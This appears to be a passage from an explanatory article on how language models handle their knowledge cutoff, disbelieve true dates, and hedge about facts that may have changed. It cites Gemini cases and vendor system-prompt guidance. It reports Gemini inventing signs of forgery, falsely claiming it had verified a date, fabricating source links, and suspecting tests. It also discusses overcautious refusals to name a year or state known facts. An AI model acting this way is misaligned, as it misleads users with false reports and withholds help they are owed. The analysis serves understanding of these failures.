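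Later knowledge can also affect an answer even when the model doesn't remember the outcome. A model pretending to be in 2019 might forecast low office rents for 2021 because it knows about the pandemic, even if it never learned what happened to rents. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, makes this distinction and offers a way to check, with little effort and without looking inside the model, whether it knows about a period. Better prompts may help with these indirect effects. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests prompting on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions and reports mixed success.

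The prompts in that study simply impose an earlier cutoff. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers. This worked better than both direct answering and step-by-step reasoning on three benchmarks, and the gains were largest where the knowledge from after the cutoff was only causally related to the question.

### Models trained only on older text

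A more reliable way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on text from before a given year, as several groups have done. Qian and colleagues tested eleven such models from the TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT families, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. The models often chose the first option whatever the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer.

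Accuracy was between 25 and 30 percent both before and after each model's cutoff, about what guessing would achieve. The largest difference between the two periods was 4 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. These models can't leak outcomes that weren't in their training data, but they also learned hardly any of the older facts, so the test is weak evidence of how a capable model with a strict cutoff would behave.

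Size is the likely reason. The ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models have 1.3 to 1.55 billion weights, compared with 70 billion for Llama-3.3-70B. A developer also has to train a separate model from scratch for every cutoff. Gao and colleagues mention a newer effort, still small, with 4 billion weights and a trillion tokens of dated text.

### "I do not know this" and "this is after my cutoff"

A model that lacks an answer can give two explanations, and either can be true without the other. The table applies both to the example model, whose training cutoff is January 2026.

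| Question | "I do not know this" | "This is after my cutoff" |
|---|---|---|
| A small company's share price in March 2014 | Probably true | False |
| The US unemployment rate for October 2025 | True, because a government shutdown left no figure | False |
| The US unemployment rate for October 2026 | True | True |
| The 2026 World Cup winner, after the user has named it | False | True |

The first explanation is about what the model can recall, while the second requires it to compare the event's date with its cutoff date, and it may be wrong about either. If a question gives no date, as with the unfamiliar airline merger, the model may not be able to tell whether the event is recent, obscure or invented. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) therefore tests events after the cutoff, obscure facts and invented things separately. It also cites earlier work in which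 models failed to hedge about events near their cutoff, where the two explanations are hardest to separate.

FinDendro's figures show that a model's admission of ignorance is only weak evidence that a fact dates from after the model's knowledge ended. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 controlled facts from after that point, but also of 46 percent of the 1,109 earlier ones, or about 510. It was therefore only about twice as likely to disclaim a late fact as an early one. Of the 741 facts it disclaimed, 31 percent were late, compared with 17 percent of all the controlled facts.

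A model's statement that it doesn't know a fact is also weak evidence of ignorance. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 510 facts from before the boundary, but picked the right value for 75 percent of them. For the facts it disclaimed from after the boundary, it picked the right value 33 percent of the time.

GPT-5 almost never claimed to know facts from after its boundary, while Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know 22 percent of the facts from after its own. A claim to know is therefore much more informative when it comes from GPT-5, but a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of model produced it. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, dates from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

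## When models disbelieve the true date

A model that guesses the wrong year does little harm if it drops the guess as soon as someone states the real date. Some models instead dispute the date, or accept it in their answers while treating it as part of a story in their reasoning. Both are forms of date disbelief, in which a model doubts or denies that a true stated date is real. Most public examples involve Google's Gemini models.

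### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had access a day early. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told the model the date, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in them. In Karpathy's own account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it also argued that real Wikipedia entries were fake and pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails.

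Karpathy eventually noticed he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines he had shown it, found that they were real and apologized. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," but the model does not have an internal clock. It also found news he had not mentioned, such as Nvidia's market value of $4.54 trillion.

Karpathy suspected that he had been using an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the developer and the user had given the model conflicting dates, and some doubt was reasonable. The model's claim to have found giveaways of forgery in the articles and pictures is harder to excuse. Both were real, so the model must have invented the giveaways or misread ordinary details to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

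### True news read as fiction

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user told the model that the date was April 3, 2025. The model's reasoning listed four explanations: a typo, a user mistaken about the year, a test, and a computer clock set to the wrong year. It did not include the possibility that the user was right.

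Someone else in the thread had shared a security camera picture, and Gemini disputed the year on it. The user played along and eventually convinced Gemini that the pictures came from the future. Unless Gemini was playing along too, it accepted a message from 2025 more readily than the idea that a year had passed since its training text ended.

In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model reported that it had confirmed a false date by checking the New York Times, the Associated Press and a website that shows the time. A live copy of the time website would have shown the real date, so either the check never happened or the model read an old copy. The model also treated its failure to open a recent news link as evidence that the link came from the future, which is very weak evidence because links fail for many reasons. A developer who wants to know whether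 a model has checked the date should look at the log of its tool calls rather than rely on what the model reports.

Gemini 3 Pro still disbelieved the true date even when it could search. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) published the model's reasoning about several questions from February of that year.

| Question | Information from 2026 | Gemini's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
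| Who leads the Department of War? | News stories that mentioned a second Trump term | An alternate reality or satire |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | Search results about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 | Fictional models from hypothetical scenarios |
| Did the vice president host a certain show from the White House? | News stories and a stated date of February 12, 2026 | Simulated search results in a test |
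| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The year itself | A request for predictions, a fictional setting or a wrong system clock |

Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, according to jefftk, but it spent a lot of time and text constructing scenarios. For the first question, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. Someone who read only the answers would miss most of the disbelief.

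Stating the date made matters worse in the question about the vice president, because the model took it as further evidence of a test. People commonly advise putting today's date in the prompt, as one reply did when raoul (2026) complained in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* that Gemini had mistaken a true 2026 date in a log for a bug. This helps a model that merely lacks the date, but it may not help one that reads the date as part of a scenario.

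Some answers get worse when a model disbelieves the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool accepted the model's offer to add sources for a website's statements about a war. All the links were dead because the model had made them up, and it then explained that it thought 2026 was in the future. The version of Gemini on Google's website gave the same user several working, up-to-date links.

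### Where Gemini learned to doubt dates

The best evidence about the cause comes from experiments that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in 2026. The team had already applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind reported in the previous post of the series that these models behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. This suggested that reinforcement learning mattered less than expected, so the team turned to the fine-tuning data.

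Developers often have an existing model, the teacher, write the example responses in that data. The team had found that deleting the examples that show a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. One habit it studied was "date confusion". The test has 800 prompts that ask a model to summarize documents dated 2026. Another model reads each response, including the reasoning, and judges whether it expresses doubt that the year is really 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that do.

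For comparison, the team used the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that does not doubt the date in this test. It fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from that data. The resulting model doubted the date when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the original responses in the Olmo data, which two other companies' models had written. The starting weights and the prompts were the same, so the responses must have made the difference.

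The team also used two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, as teachers. The new model's score tended to follow its teacher's but was consistently lower. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

The cases that mattered most were the 734, out of 10,000, in which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date.

| Source of the 734 responses | Source of the other 9,266 responses | Date confusion |
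|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present, with almost no reduction |

Seven percent of the data was enough to produce the trait. Replacing those responses with Olmo's removed it, but deleting them barely helped. Google DeepMind suggests that the trait comes most strongly from the prompts about dates but also fits the rest of Gemini's responses, so it returns when nothing in the data contradicts it. Olmo's 734 responses contradict it because they show an assistant handling dates in the ordinary way.

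The researchers do not know how the trait returns. The model may infer from the remaining data what kind of assistant it should be, including how that assistant would react to a surprising date. Or it may generalize from mild expressions of doubt that the filter missed. In subliminal learning, a model picks up unrelated traits from a teacher that started from the same initial weights. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights, so the researchers count their results as evidence against that explanation.

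The experiments also don't show how the first Gemini model acquired the trait. They show how one Gemini model can pass it to the next, but the teacher was a finished Gemini model that already doubted dates, and the prompts were Olmo's, not Google's.

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried to add good traits instead of removing bad ones. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented documents about a Gemini with those traits, and then on sample conversations that displayed them. The tests covered, for example, whether a model playing a therapist would confirm a client's delusions and whether a model would break rules to reach a goal, but none concerned dates.

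Two of the results still matter for training a model to handle dates. Early versions trained on the documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Similarly, a model might explain that its knowledge is a year old and then reject this year's news. The team also trained a model on examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague, and it began asking constantly, even about "What is 1+1?" A model trained only on examples of accepting the stated date might stop noticing dates that are obviously wrong.

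### Which part of the reasoning fails

A model can reject a true date because it has a bad prior over the lag, because it gives too little weight to what people tell it, or because it has learned to suspect that it is being tested. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows where each error enters:

odds that the date is genuine = g/(1 − g) × m/f × r₁ × r₂ × …

Here g is the share of stated dates that are genuine, m is the probability that a genuine date would fall in this month, and f is the probability that a fictional one would. Each r is how many times more likely a further piece of evidence is if the date is genuine than if it is fictional. A model that assumes no lag makes m far too small. A model that distrusts testimony sets every r too close to 1. Suspicion of tests lowers g and can also lower the r's, since a careful tester would supply matching evidence.

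The records clearly show a bad prior. Gemini 2.5 compared the user's date with its own default year and considered only reasons the user might be wrong. With the invented figures used earlier, assuming no lag is enough to lower the probability that the date is genuine from 0.996 to 0.31. But enough evidence should outweigh a bad prior. Suppose that the first two factors put the odds at a million to one against the true date, and that each news article is 20 times as likely if the date is genuine. After five independent articles, the odds are 20⁵ to 1,000,000, or 3.2 to 1 in favor, a probability of 76 percent.

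Karpathy's articles had no such effect because the model explained each one as another forgery. If a forger would produce exactly the same article, r is 1, and a thousand such articles are no better than none. Gemini's suspicion was partly justified, since all of the material reached it through one person, who could have faked everything. The search tool provided better evidence because the model could choose what to look up, and Karpathy had not planted the story about Nvidia's market value. The model's mistake in his case can be described as too much distrust of a user, combined with a bad prior.

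That description does not fit the later records. Gemini 3 Pro doubted both the search results and the date in the system prompt, which users do not write. It treated them as parts of a test or a story, so suspicion of the whole situation seems to explain its doubt better.

However, the suspicion may be specific to dates. Google DeepMind also swapped the responses in 2,327 cases where Gemini or Olmo mentioned possibly being in a simulation. This swap involved three times as much data as the one that removed the trait, but it affected date confusion no more than one would expect from swapping that much data. Gemini apparently did not learn to doubt dates mainly from responses about simulations.

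Outdated knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either. The Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's responses had the same pretraining as the one trained on Gemini's, and therefore the same knowledge gap. The test measured only expressed doubt, so the Olmo-trained model might still have named 2024 if asked the year. The most likely explanation is that Gemini treats the true date as unlikely because it doesn't allow for the lag since its training cutoff, and that fine-tuning has taught it to explain the mismatch as fiction instead of as the passage of time. If so, a realistic prior over the lag would prevent most cases, because a date 14 months after the cutoff would need no special explanation.

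### When doubt is reasonable

Some suspicion is sensible. For example, after the US captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, false pictures of the event spread within hours or days. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) used a watermark detector to confirm that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. One widely shared image showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) points out that the agents in the authentic pictures were not wearing fatigues.

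A model that correctly rejected the image as fake would still have been wrong to conclude that there had been no capture, since people also make fake pictures of real events. Several chatbots denied the event. ChatGPT told a WIRED journalist that it had not happened, and Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, quotes it blaming the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. According to WIRED's report, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude, which also had no record of the capture, replied that it had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, then searched and answered correctly.

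Two days later, researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched and gave the right answer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Not searching explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the news so firmly. Claude's first reply relied on equally old knowledge but was accurate because it mentioned the cutoff.

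A model can also correctly recognize that it is being tested but still get the date wrong. The 800 prompts about documents from 2026 were a test, and the year was 2026. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a prompt comes from a tester. If 80 percent of testers leave the true date in place and ordinary users always do, the model should estimate the probability that the stated date is true as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1, or 82 percent.

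A model often does not need to decide whether the date it is given is true. Someone writing a story set in 2031 or testing a scheduling program at a fixed date wants the model to use the date they gave. Accepting a false date usually does little harm, while rejecting a true one can lead to invented links or a search for a bug that does not exist. Even a model that gave a date only a 31 percent chance of being true should act on it if wrongly rejecting it would do at least 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly accepting it. Accepting a false date can do more harm when someone could gain from it, for example by convincing a model that an expired security certificate is still valid.

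When a model doubts the true date, the best evidence is a clock tool that the developer controls, because nothing the user writes can change its output. The next best is a search on topics that nobody in the conversation has raised. More articles from the user add much less, since they all depend on that user's honesty.

A model should treat an unfamiliar name as almost no evidence that a source is fake if the name could date from after the model's cutoff. For example, GPT-5.2 came out after Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff. The evidence would look the same if every source were fake, so the probability of that depends entirely on how often people go to that much trouble to mislead a model about the year.

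### Newer models

It is unclear whether Gemini 4 still disputes true dates. The fine-tuning experiments used models from the Gemini 3 family, and a habit that passes from teacher model to student model could persist in later generations unless Google replaced the responses that contain it.

Training on more recent text should reduce the conflict for a while. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* states a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. A model like this might accept that the year is 2026 and still assume that a product from mid-2025 is made up, because its knowledge of 2026 is limited to other fields.

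Public evidence also does not settle whether the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic disbelieve the true date. OpenAI supplies its models with the date, but that would not be enough to prevent disbelief, since Gemini 3 Pro doubted a date in its own prompt. Anyone could run a version of the 800-prompt test on these models, but the documents would need later dates, because a model with training text up to June 2026 could pass the original test just by knowing about 2026. Documents dated 2027 or 2028 would show whether it can accept a year beyond its training text.

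## Hedging about facts that may have changed

A model that accepts a stated date of March 2027 still has to decide which of its facts are current. The example model's training text stops fourteen months earlier. In that time, the heights of mountains stay the same, but some prime ministers leave office and elections take place whose results are not in the training text. Temporal hedging means marking an answer as possibly out of date, with a date, a probability or an offer to check. Without any hedging, a model presents outdated facts as current, but hedging every answer makes the good ones hard to find among the warnings.

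### How quickly facts expire

Some facts don't change, such as Uruguay's win in the first soccer World Cup in 1930. Historians may correct the record of a past event, but the passage of time alone doesn't make it wrong. Other facts are true for a while and then stop being true, such as the newest version of a software library, the head of a government, or the rent in a particular city. For an event after the training cutoff, the model has no stored answer that could become outdated, and it can only estimate how often such events happen.

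Whether an answer can go out of date depends on the question's wording as well as its subject. The answer to "Who is prime minister?" can change, but adding a date, as in "Who was prime minister in January 2026?", fixes the answer. A model can likewise add a date to its own statements so that they stay true. "In January 2026 the newest version was 7" will still be true after later versions are released.

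For a decaying fact, the simplest assumption is that it has the same small chance of changing in every month. Call that chance the rate, r. The fact survives one month with probability 1 − r and survives t months with probability (1 − r)^t, which for small r is very close to

P(still true) = exp(−r × t)

The rate is 1 divided by the mean duration, or 0.69 divided by the half-life, which is the time it takes for half of such facts to change. The durations below are illustrative.

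| Fact | Duration | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version of a fast-moving library | Half-life of 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Head of a government | Mean of 4 years | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| Chief executive of a company | Mean of 7 years | 93% | 87% | 75% |
| Capital city | Mean of 500 years | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Without a stated date the model doesn't know t, so it has to average over its credences for the lag:

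P(still true) = Σ c(t) × exp(−r × t)

where c(t) is the credence that the lag is t months. Suppose the example model gives 30 percent to a lag of 8 months, 40 percent to 14 and 30 percent to 20. The head of government is then still in office with probability 75 percent, the same as if the model had simply used the average lag of 14 months. For the library the shortcut fails. The average lag gives 3.9 percent, but the full calculation gives 6.6 percent, because most of the chance that version 7 is still the newest comes from the possibility that the lag is short.

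A model should count a fact's age from when it last had good evidence of it, which is the effective cutoff for that subject and not the training cutoff. If the model's last solid knowledge of the library dates from June 2025, then in March 2027 it is 21 months old, and its chance of being current is under 1 percent. The model may also not know how quickly the fact changes. If a library is as likely to have a half-life of two years as of three months, the chance that its version is unchanged after a year is about 38 percent, compared with 6 percent if the half-life is known to be three months.

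Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed having models predict how long a fact will remain true. They used the predictions to lower confidence in answers that had probably expired and to decide when to look for newer information. The models of that time are obsolete, but a model still needs to estimate how long facts last, and it can reasonably learn this from its training text. For example, it can work out how often a country changes prime minister from a text that records every change since 1950, even though the text can't include the next change.

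### Elections and other schedules

A constant rate poorly describes jobs that change hands on fixed days. Before the handover, it underestimates the chance that the holder is still in office, and afterward it greatly overestimates that chance. Nine US presidents have died in office or resigned in about 237 years, a rate of a little under 4 percent a year. At that rate, the president of January 2026 has about a 96 percent chance of still being in office in March 2027, but the formula with a four-year mean gives only 75 percent. The next scheduled handover is on January 20, 2029, and a president who can't run again will certainly be gone after it, but the formula would still give him a 46 percent chance of being in office that February.

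The fix is to use the rate only for unscheduled departures and to multiply by the chance of surviving each scheduled vote that has already happened. Suppose a prime minister faces an election in November 2026 and has a 60 percent chance of staying on. The example model has no stated date and is 70 percent confident that November has passed. If we ignore unscheduled departures, the probability that the prime minister is still in office is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 percent. A stated date of October 2026 would raise this to nearly 100 percent, and a stated date of March 2027 would lower it to 60 percent. A stated date helps most with facts like this one, where the probability changes sharply on a single day.

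Schedules can also help a model guess the new answer. A new version of the programming language Python comes out every October. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 would have version 3.14 in its training text and could infer that 3.15 was due that October. Willison (2026) welcomed Python 3.15 in a blog post on October 12, 2026. If the model estimates that it is now 2027, "probably 3.15" is a better answer than "3.14", even though its training text contains no report of the release.

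### Why refusing to name a year is not cautious

The date is itself a fact that decays, and faster than most. Asked for the year, a model may reply that it has no way of knowing. That sounds modest, but the Brier score shows what it costs. Suppose the model's credences are 0.4 for 2026, 0.5 for 2027 and 0.1 for 2028, and the year is in fact 2027. Its penalty is

0.4² + (0.5 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.42

A refusal contains no probabilities, so we have to assign some to score it. A generous choice is 0.1 for each of ten years.

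| Answer | Penalty if it is 2026 | Penalty if it is 2027 | Penalty if it is 2028 | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| Even spread over ten years | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Certainly 2026 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Certainly 2027 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The last column averages the penalties for the three years, weighted by the probability the model gives each year. An even spread over N years always scores 1 − 1/N if the true year is among them, so a vaguer refusal, which covers more years, only brings the penalty closer to 1. Refusing scores better than false certainty, and better than the estimate in the one case in ten where the year is 2028, but on average its penalty is about 50% higher than the estimate's.

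The score doesn't measure what happens after a refusal. A user who wants the year to date a letter can look at a phone, but a model halfway through a task has to use some year when it writes a search query or works out someone's age. If it won't estimate the date, it will probably fall back on its default year. Refusing to give a year and then assuming 2025 anyway is the worst combination. Writing "Probably 2027, but I can't see a clock" takes no longer than refusing, and it lets the user know what the rest of the answer depends on.

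### Too much hedging and too little

Several of the experiments described earlier also measure whether models decline the right questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues provide the most direct test for facts that go out of date, using questions about recurring events and posts. After fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models declined 54 percent of these questions and answered a little over half of the rest correctly. That is far better than before fine-tuning, but the models should still hedge the answers they give.

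Claude Sonnet 4 showed a better pattern on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions. Its average score fell after February 2023 as its refusals rose, but assuming refusals scored zero, it earned about 1.76 out of 2 points per question it answered, both before and after the drop. Its knowledge of the later period was more limited or less certain, and it answered fewer questions instead of answering them worse. We can't tell from the figures how many of the refused questions it could have answered.

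Qian and colleagues' economic data can show when hedging is justified, at least for multiple-choice questions. If GPT-5 had refused to choose a value whenever it disclaimed knowledge, it would have withheld about 380 right answers to avoid about 130 wrong ones on facts from before its knowledge cutoff. On facts from after the cutoff, it would have withheld about 76 right answers, mostly lucky or well-judged guesses, to avoid 155 wrong ones. Its disclaimers were therefore needlessly cautious for the earlier facts but sensible for the later ones.

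A model's maker can also cause needless hedging by putting the wrong cutoff date in the system prompt. In an OpenAI forum thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt, and declined to "state reliably" anything later. OpenAI's documentation gives August 31, 2025, and another participant got the model to produce news up to June 2025 without a web search. These are users' reports about a hidden prompt, but if they are right, one wrong line made the model withhold about a year of facts it had learned in training. Makers state the cutoff because models' own reports of it are unreliable, but a model that relies on the stated date will hedge wrongly if that date is wrong.

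A model needs a different kind of hedge for events after its training cutoff, because true and invented reports of them are equally unfamiliar to it. ChatGPT flatly denied that the US had captured Nicolás Maduro, which would have been right only if the report had been invented. Claude limited its reply to what it knew as of a stated date, so the reply was accurate whether or not the report was true.

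### What Anthropic instructs

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated November 9, 2026, it asks Claude to answer as a "highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in. This describes the task well. A well-informed person in May 2026 who knew that their words would reach someone in March 2027 would state the capital of France without a hedge, but when naming a prime minister, they would say what date their information was from.

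The prompt doesn't apply one rule to every subject, however.

| Subject | What Anthropic asks of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Officeholders and other current news | Give the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point to web search |
| Claims about events after May 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny them without a search |
| Message limits and prices for Claude | Say that it doesn't know and point to the support site |
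| Dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child | Find the product's label; without a search, give no number from memory |
| Helpline for eating disorders | Give a different organization's number, because the older line has closed |

The differences make sense if we consider how much harm an error could do as well as how likely it is. A medicine's label probably changes less often than a cabinet does, so a model using only the decay formula would quote the dose and hedge about who the minister is. Anthropic does the reverse because a wrong dose can injure a child. A helpline's details can also change, and an error there could be similarly harmful. Years of web pages list the old organization, and someone in distress who reaches a dead line may not try again, so a general warning that the number might be outdated would help little.

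The rule about later claims is sensible as long as the model doesn't assume that a claim it can't verify is as likely to be false as true. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar airline merger had an 81 percent chance of being real and recent. The model can say that it has no record of the merger and then answer on the assumption that the user is right. This gives the user a useful answer if the merger is real, while making clear that the model hasn't confirmed it.

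Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, gives a slightly stricter version. If Claude can't verify a specific figure, name or web address, it should say so when giving it, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know instead of guessing. Claude can still say "probably 2027", because the usual gaps between cutoff, release and use are a real basis for that estimate. Both prompts also ask Claude to keep disclaimers brief and to mention its cutoff only when relevant. A warning on every answer doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

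The Fable 5.1 prompt gives the current date once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, attributes this placement to caching. A provider can reuse its processing of the start of an input as long as that part stays the same, so a changing date belongs at the end. He also found that Anthropic's published text leaves out the instructions for individual tools, including web search, so readers can't tell from it when Claude is supposed to search on its own.

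### Facts written into the prompt

Sometimes a developer states a fact in the system prompt instead of relying on the model to hedge. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt of February 5, 2026 contained the sentence "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States", followed by the date of his inauguration. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this sentence the model would deny that Trump was president, because it combined its knowledge cutoff with what it knew of his false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the sentence from Opus 4.7's prompt that April, which Willison attributes to the newer model's January 2026 cutoff.

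The cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge ran to the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so by Anthropic's account the model should have known who was president. Thin coverage of those last months is probably part of the answer, since the training text held four years of sentences with another president in them. But Opus 4.5 had the same reliable cutoff, and in January 2026 its published prompts did not include the sentence about the president. Neither did the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which came out twelve days after Opus 4.6 and had a reliable cutoff two months later.

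The February prompt also strengthened an instruction from the January one. The January prompt instructed Claude to tell people that things might have changed since its cutoff. The February prompt instructed it to say so "clearly", to direct people "explicitly" to web search, and to apply the rule even to events that only *might* have happened after the cutoff. Perhaps the stronger instruction made the model hedge about a fact that was safe, and the sentence about the president was added to undo this. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.6 had the stronger instruction without the sentence.

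A later example is the notice in Opus 5's prompt about the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026. It is an exception to the rule about later claims, because Claude is to confirm these events plainly. Willison describes the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. It is also better written than the sentence about the president, because every event in it has a date and so it can't become false. The phrase "the current president" could go out of date, and someone at Anthropic would have had to remember to remove it.

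### What OpenAI and Google instruct

The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, advised models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when an error would have serious consequences (OpenAI, 2025). It listed outdated information as one source of uncertainty and suggested the phrase "If my information is up to date". It advised against expressing uncertainty as a percentage unless the user asked for one. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

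The examples in that version are less convincing than the principles. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved reply, the model searches the web and gives approximately 6,972,807 as of January 2025. In the rejected reply, it says the population is "currently" 6,109,644 according to the 2022 census, and OpenAI comments that this knowledge is likely out of date. But the two figures differ by 14 percent, far too much for two or three years of ordinary growth. The census and the United Nations estimate behind the approved reply evidently differ even for the same year, and a warning about the figure's age would have hidden that. In another example, an approved reply gives the roster of the San Francisco Giants "As of August 2023". That is honest, but a roster more than two years old is of little use to someone who wants to know who plays for the team.

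OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Both changes are relevant to questions about supposed events after the cutoff. In October, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes truthfulness about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the general attitude to uncertainty has probably survived.

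Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 leaves more to developers, advising them to include the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff in the system instructions. This is sound advice, but a year typed in by hand becomes wrong on January 1, and a model that relies on it will then confidently treat the previous year as the current one.

### Answering, hedging, asking or searching

OpenAI's ranking becomes a decision rule once we put numbers on it. The ones here are invented. Let a confident right answer be worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −4. If the answer is right with probability p, then

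plain answer: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

Hedging beats silence when p is above about 38 percent, and a plain answer beats hedging when p is above about 95 percent.

| Question, at a 12-month lag | p | Plain | Hedged | Best without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital? | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.80 | Plain |
| Who heads the government? | 78% | −0.10 | 0.51 | Hedged |
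| Is version 7 still the newest? ("Yes") | 6% | −3.70 | −0.42 | Don't say yes |

With these values, "probably 2027" at a credence of 50 percent scores 0.15, slightly better than refusing. The thresholds depend on the stakes. In a pub quiz, a confident wrong answer might lose only 1 point. The threshold for a plain answer then falls to about 71 percent, so the model should name the head of government without a hedge.

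The ranking counts every answer as right or wrong about the present, but an answer that says when it was true may be neither. "Version 7 was the newest in January 2026, and there are almost certainly newer ones" is true in every likely case and gives the user a starting point. For facts that have probably changed, such an answer is nearly always better than saying nothing.

A search that always finds the right answer scores 1, minus a penalty for the time and money it takes. For the head of government, the search is worth doing if the penalty is less than 0.49, and for the capital only if it is less than 0.01. Real searches sometimes return old pages. If the result is right 90 percent of the time and the model reports it without a hedge, it scores 0.5, no better than the hedged answer from memory. If the model also gives the page's date, it scores 0.67. A search result can be out of date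 too, but the lag is shorter than for the model's memory. The model also needs a reasonable idea of the year before it searches, or it may add the wrong one to the query, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in 2025.

Asking the user makes sense when they know something that no tool can supply, or when the answer depends on the date and the model has no clock. A person who wants to know how many weeks remain until an exam on June 10 can easily say what day it is. Even then, a question takes the user's time. OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to replace trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct. In the prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked Claude to try an available tool before asking the person, and to ask first only when it can't answer the request without the missing detail. When the task is to write a program, the model often doesn't need to ask for the date or guess it, because the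 program can read the computer's clock each time it runs.

| Response | When it is best | Cost if it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | The fact can't have changed, or almost certainly hasn't | The user acts on an outdated fact and has no reason to check it |
| Dated estimate | The fact may have changed, and the old value or a forecast is still useful | The user checks something that was fine, or overlooks the date |
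| Question to the user | The answer depends on something only they can supply | Delay and irritation |
| Search | The fact has probably changed, or an error would be serious | Time and money, or an old page that looks current |
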